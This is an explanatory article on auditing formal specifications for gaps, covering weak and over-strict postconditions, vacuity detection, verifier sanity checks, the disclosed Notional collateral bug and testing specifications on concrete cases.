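# Stress-testing formal specifications for gaps and loopholes

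## What a specification audit checks

A formal specification states what a program, circuit, controller or theorem must satisfy, in a language exact enough for a machine to check. Engineers write specifications so that they can prove things about a system for every input, including inputs nobody thought to test. The glossary of *Software is infrastructure* (2025) distinguishes this activity, formal verification, from validation, which evaluates whether a system meets its users' expectations. A specification audit validates the specification itself by checking whether it matches the intent, meaning what the people who asked for the system wanted. That intent is not written in logic, so the auditor has to look for it in people's heads, prose, examples, tests and code.

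There are several ways to specify a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers. A single function is usually specified by a precondition, which is what it may assume about its input, and a postcondition, which is what it must guarantee about its output. The sorting routine needs no precondition, since every list of whole numbers has a sorted version. An invariant is a condition that holds throughout a run, for instance that after each step of the sort the list still contains the numbers it started with. A temporal property concerns the order and timing of events, such as "every call eventually returns". *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) quotes a formula from the robotics literature that includes the clause that a quantity z stays below 1.69 at every moment from time 470 to time 491.

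The specification of a larger system is often an abstract state machine, a simplified model of the program. The model might sort a list in one step where the real program takes thousands, and the proof shows that the program never does anything the model could not do. In a proof assistant, the specification is a theorem statement, such as "for every list x, sort(x) is in ascending order". Mathematicians use the same form for claims that don't involve programs.

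### What a verifier certifies

A verifier is a program that checks an implementation or a proof against a specification. Model checkers explore the states of a model, automatic provers pass logical conditions to a solver, and proof assistants check each step of a proof that a person or another program has written.

In 2009, the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, finished a proof that its C code behaves only as its abstract specification prescribes. According to seL4's proofs page, more than 15 years of testing and deployment have revealed no functional correctness defects in the 10,000 verified lines, but small defects have turned up in every class of code that the proof left out. But the developers warn that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

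The manual for Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians and programmers use, makes the same distinction. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes a series of increasingly strict checks, from a double tick in the editor's margin to a tool that rebuilds an untrusted proof in isolation and compares the proved statement with a trusted copy. Each step rules out another way for a bad proof to pass. None establishes whether the trusted copy is right, and the risks that remain after the strictest check include "human error or misleading presentation of the theorem statement".

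### Two sets and two errors

A proof can be valid without being useful. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, shows this with a sorting routine in the verification language Dafny. The first postcondition requires only that each number in the output be less than or equal to the next, and the paper notes that many newcomers to verification stop there. But the verifier then accepts a program that only returns an empty list, because an empty list has no neighbours out of order.

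The fix is to add a second clause requiring the output to have the same elements as the input. This clause must count repeats, comparing the lists as multisets, or a routine could turn [2, 1, 1] into [1, 2] and still meet the specification. If the clause instead requires the output to equal the input, order included, no program can satisfy the specification for every list, because only lists that were already sorted have an acceptable output.

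| Postcondition | Acceptable outputs for the input [1, 6, 7, 2] | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending | [1, 2, 6, 7], but also [ ], [1, 42, 100] and endlessly many others | Too weak |
| Ascending, same elements as the input | [1, 2, 6, 7] only | As intended |
| Ascending, equal to the input | None | Too strong |

A little notation makes this general. Call an input x together with an output y a behaviour, and write P for the precondition and Q for the postcondition. The specification allows the set

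S = { (x, y) : if P(x) holds, then Q(x, y) holds }

and the intent allows some other set, I. The behaviours in S but not in I, written S \ I, are unintended permissions, and a specification that has any is too weak. The behaviours in I \ S are over-restrictions, and they make it too strong. Much of the literature calls a specification "sound" when it accepts all correct behaviour and "complete" when it rejects all incorrect behaviour, which amounts to saying that I \ S and S \ I respectively are empty.

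A proof shows that everything the program does lies in S, the set of behaviors the specification allows. The customer cares whether everything it does lies in I, the set of intended behaviors, and this follows from the proof only if S lies inside I. The verifier doesn't check that condition, so the audit has to. If the condition fails, the program may still behave as intended, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so, and a later change could introduce unintended behavior that the specification still allows.

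One specification can both accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones. If the weak sorting postcondition used "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", it would still accept the empty list, but it would reject [1, 1, 2], the correct answer for [2, 1, 1], because two neighbours are equal. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well language models write specifications, describes examples of both faults. One task required paired numbers to have no common factor above 1, but a model's specification required only that the two not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. On another task, a model's condition on the output was so elaborate that it rejected correct solutions.

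A stricter precondition, by contrast, makes S larger, because the specification doesn't constrain what a program does on inputs that violate the precondition. If the sorting routine may assume that its list has no repeated numbers, the proof doesn't cover what the routine does with [2, 1, 1].

A specification that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because weakness makes proofs easier. An over-strict postcondition often makes the proof fail, which reveals that something is wrong, although Goldweber and colleagues point out that the developer must then search the program, the proof and the specification for the cause. An over-strict postcondition can also go unnoticed if the program happens to satisfy it. For example, a merge sort may satisfy a rule that records with equal keys keep their original order, but the same rule would exclude a quicksort that the customer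 would have accepted.

Comparing S and I is also limited to what a behaviour records. A pair (x, y) does not include running time, so a sorting routine can satisfy the repaired postcondition however long it takes. Similarly, the seL4 proof of confidentiality does not cover leaks through timing, as its developers openly state, because the formal model does not include them.

### Four defects

Auditors look for four kinds of defect. One is unintended permission, just described. It becomes a loophole when a program, person or optimizer can use it to satisfy the letter of the specification while defeating its purpose. For example, a search for the shortest program that verifies will find "return the empty list".

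A vacuous guarantee holds only because the situation it concerns never arises, or because its assumptions contradict each other. If the sorting routine has a precondition that the list must have fewer than zero elements, every program satisfies the specification. In the notation above, P is never true, so S contains every behaviour.

A bad environment assumption is something the proof wrongly takes for granted about users, networks, hardware or attackers. Many sorting routines accept a comparison rule from the caller and assume that it is consistent, so that if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c. If the caller's rule violates this, the proof guarantees nothing about the result. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other things, about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, 1,200 lines of start-up code, working hardware, and the absence or good behaviour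 of devices that write to memory directly. seL4's developers argue, reasonably, that such a list is a gain because it reduces what must be trusted to a few small pieces that people can examine, though they still have to examine those pieces by some means other than the proof.

Ambiguity arises one step earlier, when the requirement itself has two readings and therefore two candidates for I. "Sort the customers by surname" doesn't specify the order of two customers named Smith. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of "remove duplicates". Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader expects [1, 2, 3, 4] and another expects [1, 3, 4], with both copies of the 2 removed. A specification can match either reading exactly and still be wrong for the person who meant the other.

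### Why an audit cannot be a proof

An auditor cannot prove that S equals I, because a proof connects one formal object to another and I is not a formal object. The auditor could write the intent down in logic as a second set, J, and prove that S equals J. Doing so may expose mistakes, but J is also a specification, so the auditor would still need to check whether J equals I. The computer scientist Alan Perlis made this point in an epigram, "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means", which the forum thread *I’m trying to track down a Dave Parnas quote* traces to ACM SIGPLAN Notices of September 1982.

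An audit can still use proofs. An auditor can prove that a sorting specification rejects the empty list as an answer to [1, 6, 7, 2], or that a kernel's specification implies that no program can change data without permission. These proofs establish facts about S, but someone must already have decided that rejecting the empty list is desirable.

The intent behind a specification does not always exist before someone tries to write it down. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, who have spent years writing precise specifications for processors and programming languages, report in *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) that the work tends to expose questions the designers had never settled. In the widely used compiler GCC, for example, one stage assumes that the origin of a pointer (a memory address) matters, while a later stage treats pointers as plain integers, and the two assumptions are incompatible. When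 an auditor finds a gap of this kind, the people in charge need to decide what they intend, because there was no single intent to deviate from.

### What stands in for intent

Since nobody can compare S with I directly, auditors compare S with evidence of what people wanted. They commonly use five sources of evidence, each of which misses different problems.

Concrete examples are the most decisive test of a specification. A postcondition that accepts [ ] as the sorted version of [1, 6, 7, 2] is clearly too weak. But each example covers only one behaviour. Lahiri adds that wrong outputs are a good test only when they resemble mistakes that people, or now AI systems, make. Hardly any broken sorting routine would return [1, 42, 100], but one that leaves out a repeated number is quite likely.

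The implementation is also evidence of what was intended, because its author had some idea of the task. An auditor can run the program and check whether the specification allows its behavior. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod stress that when the two disagree, either may be wrong. The auditor can also change the program or the specification slightly and see whether the proof still succeeds; IronSpec automates this for changes to the specification. The implementation cannot reveal a misunderstanding that its author also wrote into the specification. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) uses a reference program only to label the outputs of individual tests, because a specification extracted from code would be tied to the code's bugs. A program also fixes choices that its specification should leave open. Ji and Xu, in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via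 Fuzz Testing*, observe that a good sorting specification has to allow both quicksort and merge sort, so a difference between program and specification is often deliberate.

Ji and Xu use the test suite to judge whether a gap in the specification is an error. Programmers usually write the specification, the code and the tests at different times and think differently when writing each, so all three are less likely to contain the same mistake. If an altered program still verifies but fails a test, somebody evidently cared about the behaviour that the specification leaves free, and the gap is probably an error. Where nobody wrote a test, this method can't show whether the gap is an error. The seL4 developers keep tests even for verified code, partly to confirm that the kernel's interface is what they had in mind, which they call "testing the specification".

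A second formalization of the same requirement can catch mistakes in how the first was written. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) treats agreement between two deliberately different formal languages as evidence that a specification is right. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured what such a comparison finds and misses. Its pipeline produced two postconditions for each of 3,037 programming problems, one declarative and one executable, and then tried to prove them equivalent. The proof attempts exposed errors in 31 problems, all of which had already passed test cases and review by language models. But when one author checked 300 of the problems against their descriptions, in nine of them the two postconditions had been proved equivalent but shared the same misunderstanding. Shared mistakes were to be expected because the executable version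 was derived from the declarative one. Two people working separately from the prose description would presumably share fewer mistakes, though they would still share any error in the description itself.

Only the human reader, the last of the five, has any access to the intent itself, and it matters who that reader is. A newcomer is good at finding what is missing or unclear but has no way to detect a clear value that is wrong. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) describes a developer who asks for pending commands to expire after 60 seconds and receives a design that specifies five minutes. Someone who was absent from that conversation can read the design carefully, explain exactly when a command expires, and approve it. The same reader might well notice that the design never explains how its tests avoid writing to disk.

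### Whether reading is enough

Specifications are small compared with programs and proofs. In *VeriContest*, a collection of 1,006 verified programming problems by Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), the longest specification has 220 lines and the longest proof 1,769. Goldweber and colleagues report that people commonly defend verified systems by arguing that specifications are short enough to inspect thoroughly, but the evidence mostly suggests that being short does not make a specification easy to check.

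Siu and colleagues asked 62 people to judge temporal-logic specifications, each 17 to 49 symbols long, for robots in a game of capture the flag. A specification counted as valid only if every plan that satisfied it won the game, that is, if S lies inside I. Participants chose among three answers (valid, impossible to satisfy, or satisfiable by a losing plan) and were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to judge specifications valid, and did worst on those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped after finding one winning plan. Finding one shows only that S and I overlap, a test the weak sorting postcondition would also pass.

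Of the 62 participants, 49 had little familiarity with formal methods, and the task was new to all of them, so the 45% figure is weak evidence of how well professional reviewers would do. Still, rewriting the formulas in English brought no significant improvement, and the 13 participants who knew formal methods were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Experts do much better but still miss errors. Xie and colleagues had at least two specialists review each specification drafted by a coding agent, at about seven minutes per problem, and this first review found 45 that needed correction. They then used a tool to turn 854 of the postconditions into runnable checks and tested these on deliberately wrong outputs. Sixty postconditions, or 7%, accepted a wrong answer. Seven minutes is too short for a thorough review, and slower reading would surely have caught some of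 the sixty. When two reviewers went over the 152 postconditions that the tool could not convert, they found 13 more incomplete ones, ten of them among the 21 cases on which the pair had at first disagreed. Disagreement between reviewers seems to be an easy and fairly good way to spot incomplete specifications.

Lahiri describes a failure similar to the one in the sorting example. Expert reviewers had labelled a two-line specification for finding the common elements of two lists as "strong". It required only that every element of the result appear in both lists and that no element appear twice, so a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it.

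Specifications still need to be read by a person. Of the 14 specification errors that Wang and colleagues confirmed in their 300 problems, the human reviewer found 12, nine of which the equivalence proofs could not have caught. One of the two errors the reviewer missed was in a clause that looks correct but lacks brackets. It was meant to say, for every position i below n, "if i < n, then A exactly when B". Lean grouped it as "(if i < n, then A) exactly when B", and the resulting postcondition rejected every output.

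## Vacuous guarantees and how they are detected

The property "every request eventually receives a grant" holds in a system where no request ever occurs. Suppose an engineer proves it for a printer controller, but the request line in the model is stuck at "off" by mistake. The model checker reports success, just as it would for a controller that actually grants requests. A failed check would have produced a counterexample to study, but a success gives nobody a reason to look further. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, describe the early research on this problem as "suspecting a positive answer".

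### Replacing a part with anything at all

Linear temporal logic is a common language for such properties. In it, G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment", so the printer property becomes

G(request → F grant)

Beer and colleagues at IBM gave vacuity its first formal treatment in 1997. By their definition, a system satisfies a formula vacuously if it would still satisfy the formula when some part of it is replaced with anything else. With the request line stuck, "grant" is such a part, because the controller also satisfies "every request eventually leads to a paper jam".

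Nobody can try every replacement, but trying the one that makes the formula hardest to satisfy is enough. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model checker on the original formula. If the formula fails, there is an ordinary bug to fix and no success to suspect.
2. Rewrite each implication "a → b" as "not a, or b", and count the negations that apply to each occurrence of a signal. An even number gives the occurrence positive polarity, and an odd number gives it negative polarity. In the printer property, "request" is negative and "grant" is positive.
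3. Replace one occurrence with false if it is positive, or with true if it is negative.
4. Run the model checker on the changed formula. If it passes, the occurrence does not matter and the original success was vacuous.
5. Restore the original formula and repeat from step 3 with the next occurrence.

A single replacement is enough because making a positive occurrence true more often cannot make a formula that holds stop holding. If the formula holds with the occurrence replaced by false, it therefore holds with any other replacement. The same reasoning applies to negative occurrences, with true in place of false.

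Replacing "grant" with false in the printer property gives G(request → F false). Since false never becomes true, this reduces to G(¬request), which means that no request ever occurs. The model checker confirms this formula, so the engineer knows what is wrong. Replacing "request" with true gives G F grant, which means that grants keep coming whether or not anyone requests them.

Each occurrence requires one more run, so a formula with ten occurrences needs up to ten extra runs, although some tools reduce this number by examining which parts the original proof used. Vacuity detection for linear temporal logic is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Ball and Kupferman note that this makes it no harder than model checking.

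### Interesting witnesses

If the changed formula fails, the model checker produces a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the changed formula. This run still satisfies the original formula, as every run of the system does, so the replaced part affects whether the formula holds on it. For instance, a counterexample to "no request ever occurs" is a run in which a request occurs and a grant follows.

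Such a run is called an interesting witness. *Sanity checks in formal verification* (Kupferman, 2006) defines this as a run that satisfies the specification non-vacuously. An engineer can read it as an example of the system satisfying the property. It may also reveal a fault that the vacuity check does not look for, such as a grant that arrives ten thousand steps after the request.

Ball and Kupferman apply the same idea to test suites. If a hundred tests of the printer controller contain no request, they all satisfy the property, but they also satisfy "no request ever occurs". The engineer then has to find out whether requests can never occur in the controller, which suggests a fault in the design or the specification, or whether the tests just didn't include one. For a specification written as a program, such as a function that compares a list with its sorted version, Ball and Kupferman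 count a test suite as vacuous if it never executes some branch of that program.

### Signals that occur more than once

Replacing one occurrence at a time can miss an obvious case. The formula "grant or not grant" is true of every system, so the value of "grant" does not affect the result. But replacing the first occurrence with false leaves "not grant", and replacing the second with true leaves "grant". A system can violate both of these formulas, and then the procedure gives no warning.

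In the formula "p or not p", the two occurrences of p have to change together, but they have opposite polarities, so no single value makes the formula hardest to satisfy at both. Armoni and colleagues solved this by replacing every occurrence with a fresh signal x and requiring the formula to hold however x behaves over time. Since "x or not x" always holds, this definition correctly classifies the formula as vacuous.

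The definition is also stricter than one that only lets other formulas about the system replace the signal. For example, a controller frozen in a single state satisfies the property that "busy" never changes, G busy ∨ G ¬busy. Every formula about this controller is either permanently true or permanently false, so any of them could replace "busy", and the weaker definition would call the success vacuous. If the engineer then added an unrelated blinking light to the model, "the light is on" could not replace "busy", and the success would no longer count as vacuous even though nothing relevant had changed. Under Armoni and colleagues' definition, the success is not vacuous in either model, because x may vary even when the controller does not.

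However, replacing all occurrences together can miss redundancy that the simpler method finds. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues give the formula "there is a grant now, or the system stays up until there is a grant". An immediate grant satisfies the second half, so the first half is redundant. The simpler method detects this by replacing only the first "grant" with false. Replacing both makes the formula false, so the redundancy goes undetected. Fisman and colleagues conclude from experience with model checking that no definition is better than all the others.

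### Vacuity without a system

The methods described so far need a system that already satisfies the formula. In synthesis, where a tool generates the system from its specification, no such system exists yet. Fisman and colleagues therefore define inherent vacuity as a fault in the formula alone. A formula is inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to the stricter version in which an arbitrary signal x replaces one of its parts. Their example is

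G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant)

This requires a later grant whether or not the system is busy, so "busy" is irrelevant and the requirement means only that grants keep coming. A designer who distinguished the two situations probably wanted different behaviour in each.

A tool tests for inherent vacuity by searching for a run that satisfies the original formula but violates the stricter version for some behaviour of x. If no such run exists, the two formulas are equivalent. This test is also in PSPACE.

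Another definition calls a formula inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously, even if a different part is irrelevant in each system. Fisman and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent. Suppose each part of the formula matters in some system that satisfies it. Placing these systems side by side, as one system with many possible starting states, gives a system that satisfies the formula and in which every part matters. So if no such system exists, some single part must be irrelevant in every system that satisfies the formula. This argument requires systems that can have more than one possible run, and the equivalence fails for systems with only one.

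Testing for inherent vacuity can take doubly exponential time for systems that must respond to inputs they do not control. Deciding whether any system could meet the specification, which a synthesis tool has to do anyway, is also known to take that long. But the test would not reveal the stuck request line, because G(request → F grant) is a meaningful formula for a system in which requests occur.

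### Contradictory assumptions in program verifiers

To prove that a function meets its specification, an automatic verifier typically searches for an input that satisfies the precondition but makes the function violate the postcondition. No input satisfies a contradictory precondition, like the earlier one about lists with fewer than zero elements, so the verifier finds no violation and reports success whatever the postcondition is. A mathematical theorem with contradictory hypotheses is provable for the same reason.

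The standard test replaces the postcondition with `false` and runs the verifier again. Verification should fail, because no output satisfies `false`. If it succeeds, either the assumptions contradict each other or no execution reaches the point where the postcondition applies.

Certora makes a verifier for smart contracts (programs that hold and move assets on a blockchain) and builds this test into it. A Certora rule consists of assumptions, calls to the contract and assertions about the result. Certora's *Common Pitfalls* explains that the tool can try to prove each rule twice, the second time with the assertions replaced by "assert false" at the end. If the second proof also succeeds, the first is meaningless.

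Certora's *Checking Specifications* illustrates vacuity with a rule that any token somebody holds must exist. The rule starts from the assumption that address zero, which belongs to nobody, has a balance of zero. But the contract's balance function rejects any query about address zero, so no execution can get past the assumption, and the verifier never checks the assertion about tokens.

Contradictions can also arise from lines that are each reasonable. In an example from Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, a rule deposits money, transfers some of it and asserts that the recipient's balance is now positive. It uses the same transaction details for both calls, including the amount of currency attached. The deposit function requires attached currency, but the transfer function rejects it. One call must therefore fail, so no execution reaches the assertion.

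A rule can also be empty because its assertion cannot fail, and the "assert false" test does not detect this. *Checking Specifications* includes a rule meant to show that a transfer always moves something. It records the recipient's balance before and after the transfer, but then compares the later balance with itself. Executions do reach the assertion, so "assert false" fails as it should and gives no warning. Certora has separate checks for such cases:

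| Check | What the tool tests | Example that it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | Whether any execution reaches the end of the rule | Assuming both x > 2 and x < 1 |
| Tautology | Whether the assertion holds even without the rule's assumptions | "x < 2 or x ≥ 2" |
| Trivial invariant | Whether the invariant holds even in states the contract can never reach | "x² ≥ 0" |
| Assertion structure | Whether a simpler assertion would do | "If x < 5, then x ≥ 0", where x cannot be negative |
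| Redundant assumption | Whether an assumption excludes anything that earlier ones did not | Assuming x > 3 and then x > 2 |

In the version that *Rule Sanity Checks* documents, each of these checks runs only if the user requests it. Certora's *Vacuity* warns that, by default, the tool marks vacuous rules as verified.

The contradiction may also be in someone else's code. The security company CertiK used the Move Prover, a verifier for contracts in the language Move, on a function that creates a new coin and stores the owner's permission to issue more. The specification required the owner to have a store for that permission afterwards, and the proof succeeded. According to CertiK's *The Move Prover*, the engineers then changed the function to destroy the permission, and the proof still succeeded, as it did even with `false` as the postcondition.

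The fault was in a library belonging to the Aptos blockchain. The prover could not yet express which address one of the library's functions returned, so the library's specification gave address zero as a placeholder for every result. CertiK's function required its owner to be at a different address. The prover therefore derived that CertiK's function always aborts, and because postconditions apply only to calls that finish without aborting, any postcondition would pass. The simplest repair was to delete the placeholder and let the library function return any address. This made the library's specification less precise but removed the contradiction.

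The Move Prover has an option that looks for inconsistent assumptions, but it gave no warning until the engineers also switched on an option that treats a function that always aborts as an inconsistency. CertiK now uses both routinely but cautions that they miss some inconsistencies. One reason to expect this is that a solver can miss a contradiction that is too hard to find. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the assumptions are consistent, but finding an input that satisfies them all does. Even if the assumptions are consistent, a system that interacts with its environment may later act in a way that makes one of them false.

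### How often vacuity occurs

In the best-known estimate, which Ball and Kupferman quote, Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously when engineers first ran formal verification on a new hardware design. The IBM team added that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, its specification or its environment.

The 20% figure summarizes one team's experience with hardware in the 1990s. It applies to first runs, when models and specifications are at their roughest, so it does not estimate how many finished specifications are vacuous, and it may not carry over to software. It does suggest that vacuity was a routine problem even for specialists. Hardware tools now often check for it automatically, and Siemens, which makes the checker Questa PropCheck, reports that modern tools often flag vacuous properties as soon as the analysis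 starts.

Siemens attributes some vacuous results to overly tight constraints on the inputs and others to a mismatch between specification and design. Its example is a specification for a traffic light that turns from red straight to green. If the design is for a European light that briefly shows yellow in between, properties about the change from red to green can be vacuous. The properties and the design may each be correct for a different kind of traffic light.

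A case from January 2022 shows what can happen when nobody notices a vacuous rule. Notional, a lending platform on the Ethereum blockchain, let users borrow against currency they had deposited. An account could also designate one currency for a special type of portfolio. According to Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review*, an attacker could have exploited this in four steps:

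1. Designate one currency, such as ether, for the special portfolio.
2. Deposit a second currency, such as the dollar-linked token DAI, which the contract adds to the account's list of ordinary currencies.
3. Change the designated currency to DAI. The contract fails to remove DAI from the ordinary list.
4. Borrow against the DAI, which the contract now counts twice.

A security researcher reported the flaw on January 7 and demonstrated it on a private copy of the blockchain by draining all 26.2 million DAI from one market. Notional disabled the feature within an hour, and no user lost money. The company paid the researcher a million dollars and 100,000 of its own tokens.

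Three independent firms had audited the affected code, and Certora's verifier had checked it. Notional's *Critical Bug Payout Report* states that one formal check was "explicitly designed to detect this particular vulnerability" but was badly constructed because of human error. Goldweber and colleagues describe part of the specification as vacuous and therefore too weak to exclude the bug. They cite a post-mortem by U. Kirstein, whose title identifies the fault as "a tautological invariant".

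So the engineers had thought of the danger and written a rule against it, but the rule did not constrain the code. Certora's *5 Myths about Formally Verifying Smart Contracts* (2022) gives a simple example of such a rule, "if x = 5, then x > 0", which is true whatever the program does. Trying to prove false would not expose a rule like this, because the rule isn't contradictory. The check for trivial invariants is meant to catch this fault.

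### When vacuity is harmless

Beer and colleagues' claim that vacuous passes always indicate a real problem is too strong for the broader definitions now in use. Purandare and Somenzi note in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that the IBM algorithm covered only a restricted set of properties, and that later researchers extended vacuity detection to more expressive specifications and finer details of each formula. A more thorough search can also flag more things that are not mistakes.

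For example, a printer controller might offer the printer to each user in turn, whether or not they ask. This controller satisfies G F grant, so "request" does not affect whether the original property holds, and the procedure reports vacuity. But the controller serves every request, and the vacuity shows only that it does more than the specification requires.

Other properties are vacuous by design. For example, a junction's specification might require an alarm whenever two conflicting lights are both green, which the engineers hope never happens. A vacuous result confirms that it never happens in the model, but it is not evidence that the alarm would work if a hardware fault turned both lights green.

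Redundant assumptions and trivial invariants can be harmless too. Certora recommends starting with the basic checks, which cover vacuity and trivial invariants, because the full set flags some correct rules. A warning about contradictory assumptions deserves more attention, since a rule that no execution can complete has checked nothing.

### Why a non-vacuous property can still be too weak

A vacuity check changes only what the specification contains, so it cannot detect a missing requirement. The printer property can hold non-vacuously in a controller that grants the printer to two users at once, or that makes every user wait a year. Ball and Kupferman add that designers often write the specification themselves, so they have probably also overlooked any behaviour it leaves out.

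The tests for contradictory assumptions are even weaker. "Assert false" shows only that at least one input reaches the assertions. A rule about transfers could pass this test even if its assumptions allowed only transfers of zero tokens. Certora acknowledges that the check is "not a good measure of coverage".

The result of a vacuity check can depend heavily on the program, as with the weak sorting specification, which requires only that the output be in ascending order. For a program that always returns the empty list, the check would give a warning, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers to compare and the proof still succeeds when the comparison is replaced with false. For a correct merge sort, the proof depends on the comparison, so the check gives no warning. It also gives no warning for a program that returns [1, 42, 100] for every input.

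## Testing a specification on small concrete cases

An auditor who knows that sorting [1, 6, 7, 2] gives [1, 2, 6, 7] can test a sorting specification without a sorting program. The specification should accept this input and output, and reject the same input paired with a wrong output such as [1, 2, 7]. Unlike a vacuity check, such a test can reveal a missing requirement, because the expected answer comes from outside the specification.

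### Soundness and completeness scores

The soundness score is the share of correct pairs that the specification accepts, and a score below 1 means the specification is too strong. The completeness score is the share of wrong pairs that it rejects, and a score below 1 means it is too weak.

The table shows the results of testing two sorting specifications on eight input-output pairs. The weak postcondition requires only that the output be in ascending order. The other specification also requires the output to contain the same values as the input, but does not restrict how often each value occurs.

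| Input | Output | Correct? | Ascending | Ascending, same values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 6, 7, 2] | [1, 2, 6, 7] | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| [2, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 2] | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| [1, 6, 7, 2] | [1, 6, 7, 2] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1, 6, 7, 2] | [1, 2, 7] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1, 6, 7, 2] | [1, 2, 6, 8] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2, 1, 1] | [2, 1, 1] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
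| [2, 1, 1] | [1, 2] | No | Accepts | Accepts |
| [2, 1, 1] | [ ] | No | Accepts | Rejects |

Both specifications accept the two correct pairs, so both have a soundness score of 1. The weak postcondition rejects two of the six wrong pairs, for a completeness score of 0.33. The stricter specification rejects five, for a score of 0.83. A specification that also counted repeats would reject all six.

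The completeness score depends heavily on which wrong outputs the auditor picks. If all six wrong outputs had been out of order, the weak postcondition would have scored 1. The score is therefore most useful for comparing specifications on the same tests. A wrongly accepted input-output pair is more useful for repairing a specification. For example, a specification that accepts [1, 2] as the sorted version of [2, 1, 1] evidently doesn't check that repeated elements are kept.

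Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, automatically generated up to five wrong outputs per test by altering the correct ones. The script flips true and false, adds a small random number to an integer or subtracts one, changes a character in a string or appends one, and drops an element from a list or inserts one. The specification for finding common elements, which reviewers had labelled "strong", scored 0.6. For two lists that share the numbers 4 and 5, it accepted either [4] or [5] as a complete answer.

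An altered output can still be correct, however. The common elements could also be returned as [5, 4], so a good specification may score below 1.

Preconditions need tests too. *Verus-SpecGym* gives the example of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. A precondition that requires each element to be strictly larger than the one before wrongly excludes [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. A precondition that checks only the list's length wrongly admits [3, 2, 3], which isn't sorted.

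The wrong outputs that a specification should reject come from real mistakes on the contest site Codeforces, where competitors can "hack" a rival's solution by finding an input on which it fails. Each successful hack supplies a valid input and the wrong output a real program gave for it. For one model, 77% of specifications passed the tests of what they should accept, but only 58% also passed the tests of what they should reject.

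*Verus-SpecGym* calls a specification "sound" if it rejects everything wrong and "complete" if it accepts everything right, the reverse of the usage here. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) use the terms as *Verus-SpecGym* does in *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 programming problems with specifications in Lean.

### Asking a solver

Dafny normally tries to prove that a function's code satisfies its postcondition. Lahiri's script replaces the code with a single assignment. To test the common-elements specification, it fixes the inputs as [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], sets the result to [4, 5], and has Dafny try to prove the postcondition. The proof should succeed with this result and fail when the script substitutes a wrong one, such as [6]. The method can handle specifications that a computer can't execute, because nothing in the test has to run.

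A failed proof is ambiguous because the solver may have missed a proof that exists. Lahiri therefore tries wrong outputs only on specifications that have already passed with the correct ones. The two proofs differ in a single value, so both should need much the same reasoning, and a failure with the wrong output probably means that the specification rejects it. Lahiri presents this as a conjecture. *Verus-SpecGym* doesn't rely on it. Its evaluator has the verifier try to prove that the specification accepts the case and, separately, that it rejects the case, and counts only a successful proof as an answer.

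The solver can also fail to confirm that a correct output meets the specification. A specification might define a prime as a number that no smaller number above 1 divides. To confirm that 97 is prime, the solver has to check every number from 2 to 96, but solvers usually try only a few values suggested by the formula. Recursive functions can cause the same failure. If a specification counts the items in a list by counting the rest of the list and adding one, the solver must unfold the definition once per item, but Dafny limits how far it unfolds.

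Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in an existing Dafny collection. Many of the others failed because the script misread their files. Among the 64, the completeness scores mostly matched the reviewers' labels, but two more specifications labeled "strong" were too weak. One, for a function that finds the largest difference between any two elements of a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a program could return a billion for a list of small numbers.

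### Proving a small client program

People verify a library function so that other programs can rely on it. If the specification is too weak, people writing those programs can't prove anything useful about the function's result. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, April 2026) audits specifications for this weakness using small proof-oriented tests. Each test is a short program that calls a verified function on a concrete input, with a proof that the result must be the expected one. The proof may use the function's specification but not its code.

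Their test for insertion sort has four steps:

1. Create the list [3, 1, 2] and a counter that starts at zero. The counter is a "ghost" variable, which exists only in the proof.
2. Call the verified sorting function.
3. Prove that the list is now [1, 2, 3]. The specification promises a sorted rearrangement of the input, so the proof has to show that [1, 2, 3] is the only one.
4. Prove that the counter is at most 3, the largest number of comparisons that insertion sort should need for three elements.

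The proof in step 3 rules out every wrong output for this input, so nobody has to choose which ones to try. Step 4 tests a limit on running time, which an ordinary input-output pair doesn't test.

Such a proof would also succeed vacuously if the postcondition rejected every output. Running the test guards against this. The check on the sorted list remains in the compiled program.

Swamy and Lahiri applied the method to AutoCLRS, a library in which AI agents had written and verified the algorithms of a standard textbook. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) describes the library as a substantial start but still far from polished. Agents also wrote the tests, and the first round exposed gaps in eight algorithms.

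| Algorithm | Purpose | Gap in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Hash table | Stores keys for fast lookup | Insertion may fail even when there is room |
| Binary search tree in an array | Keeps keys in order | A search need not find a key just inserted |
| Union-find | Tracks which items belong together | Does not preserve a bound on the trees' ranks |
| Breadth-first search | Explores a network outwards from one point | Does not promise shortest paths |
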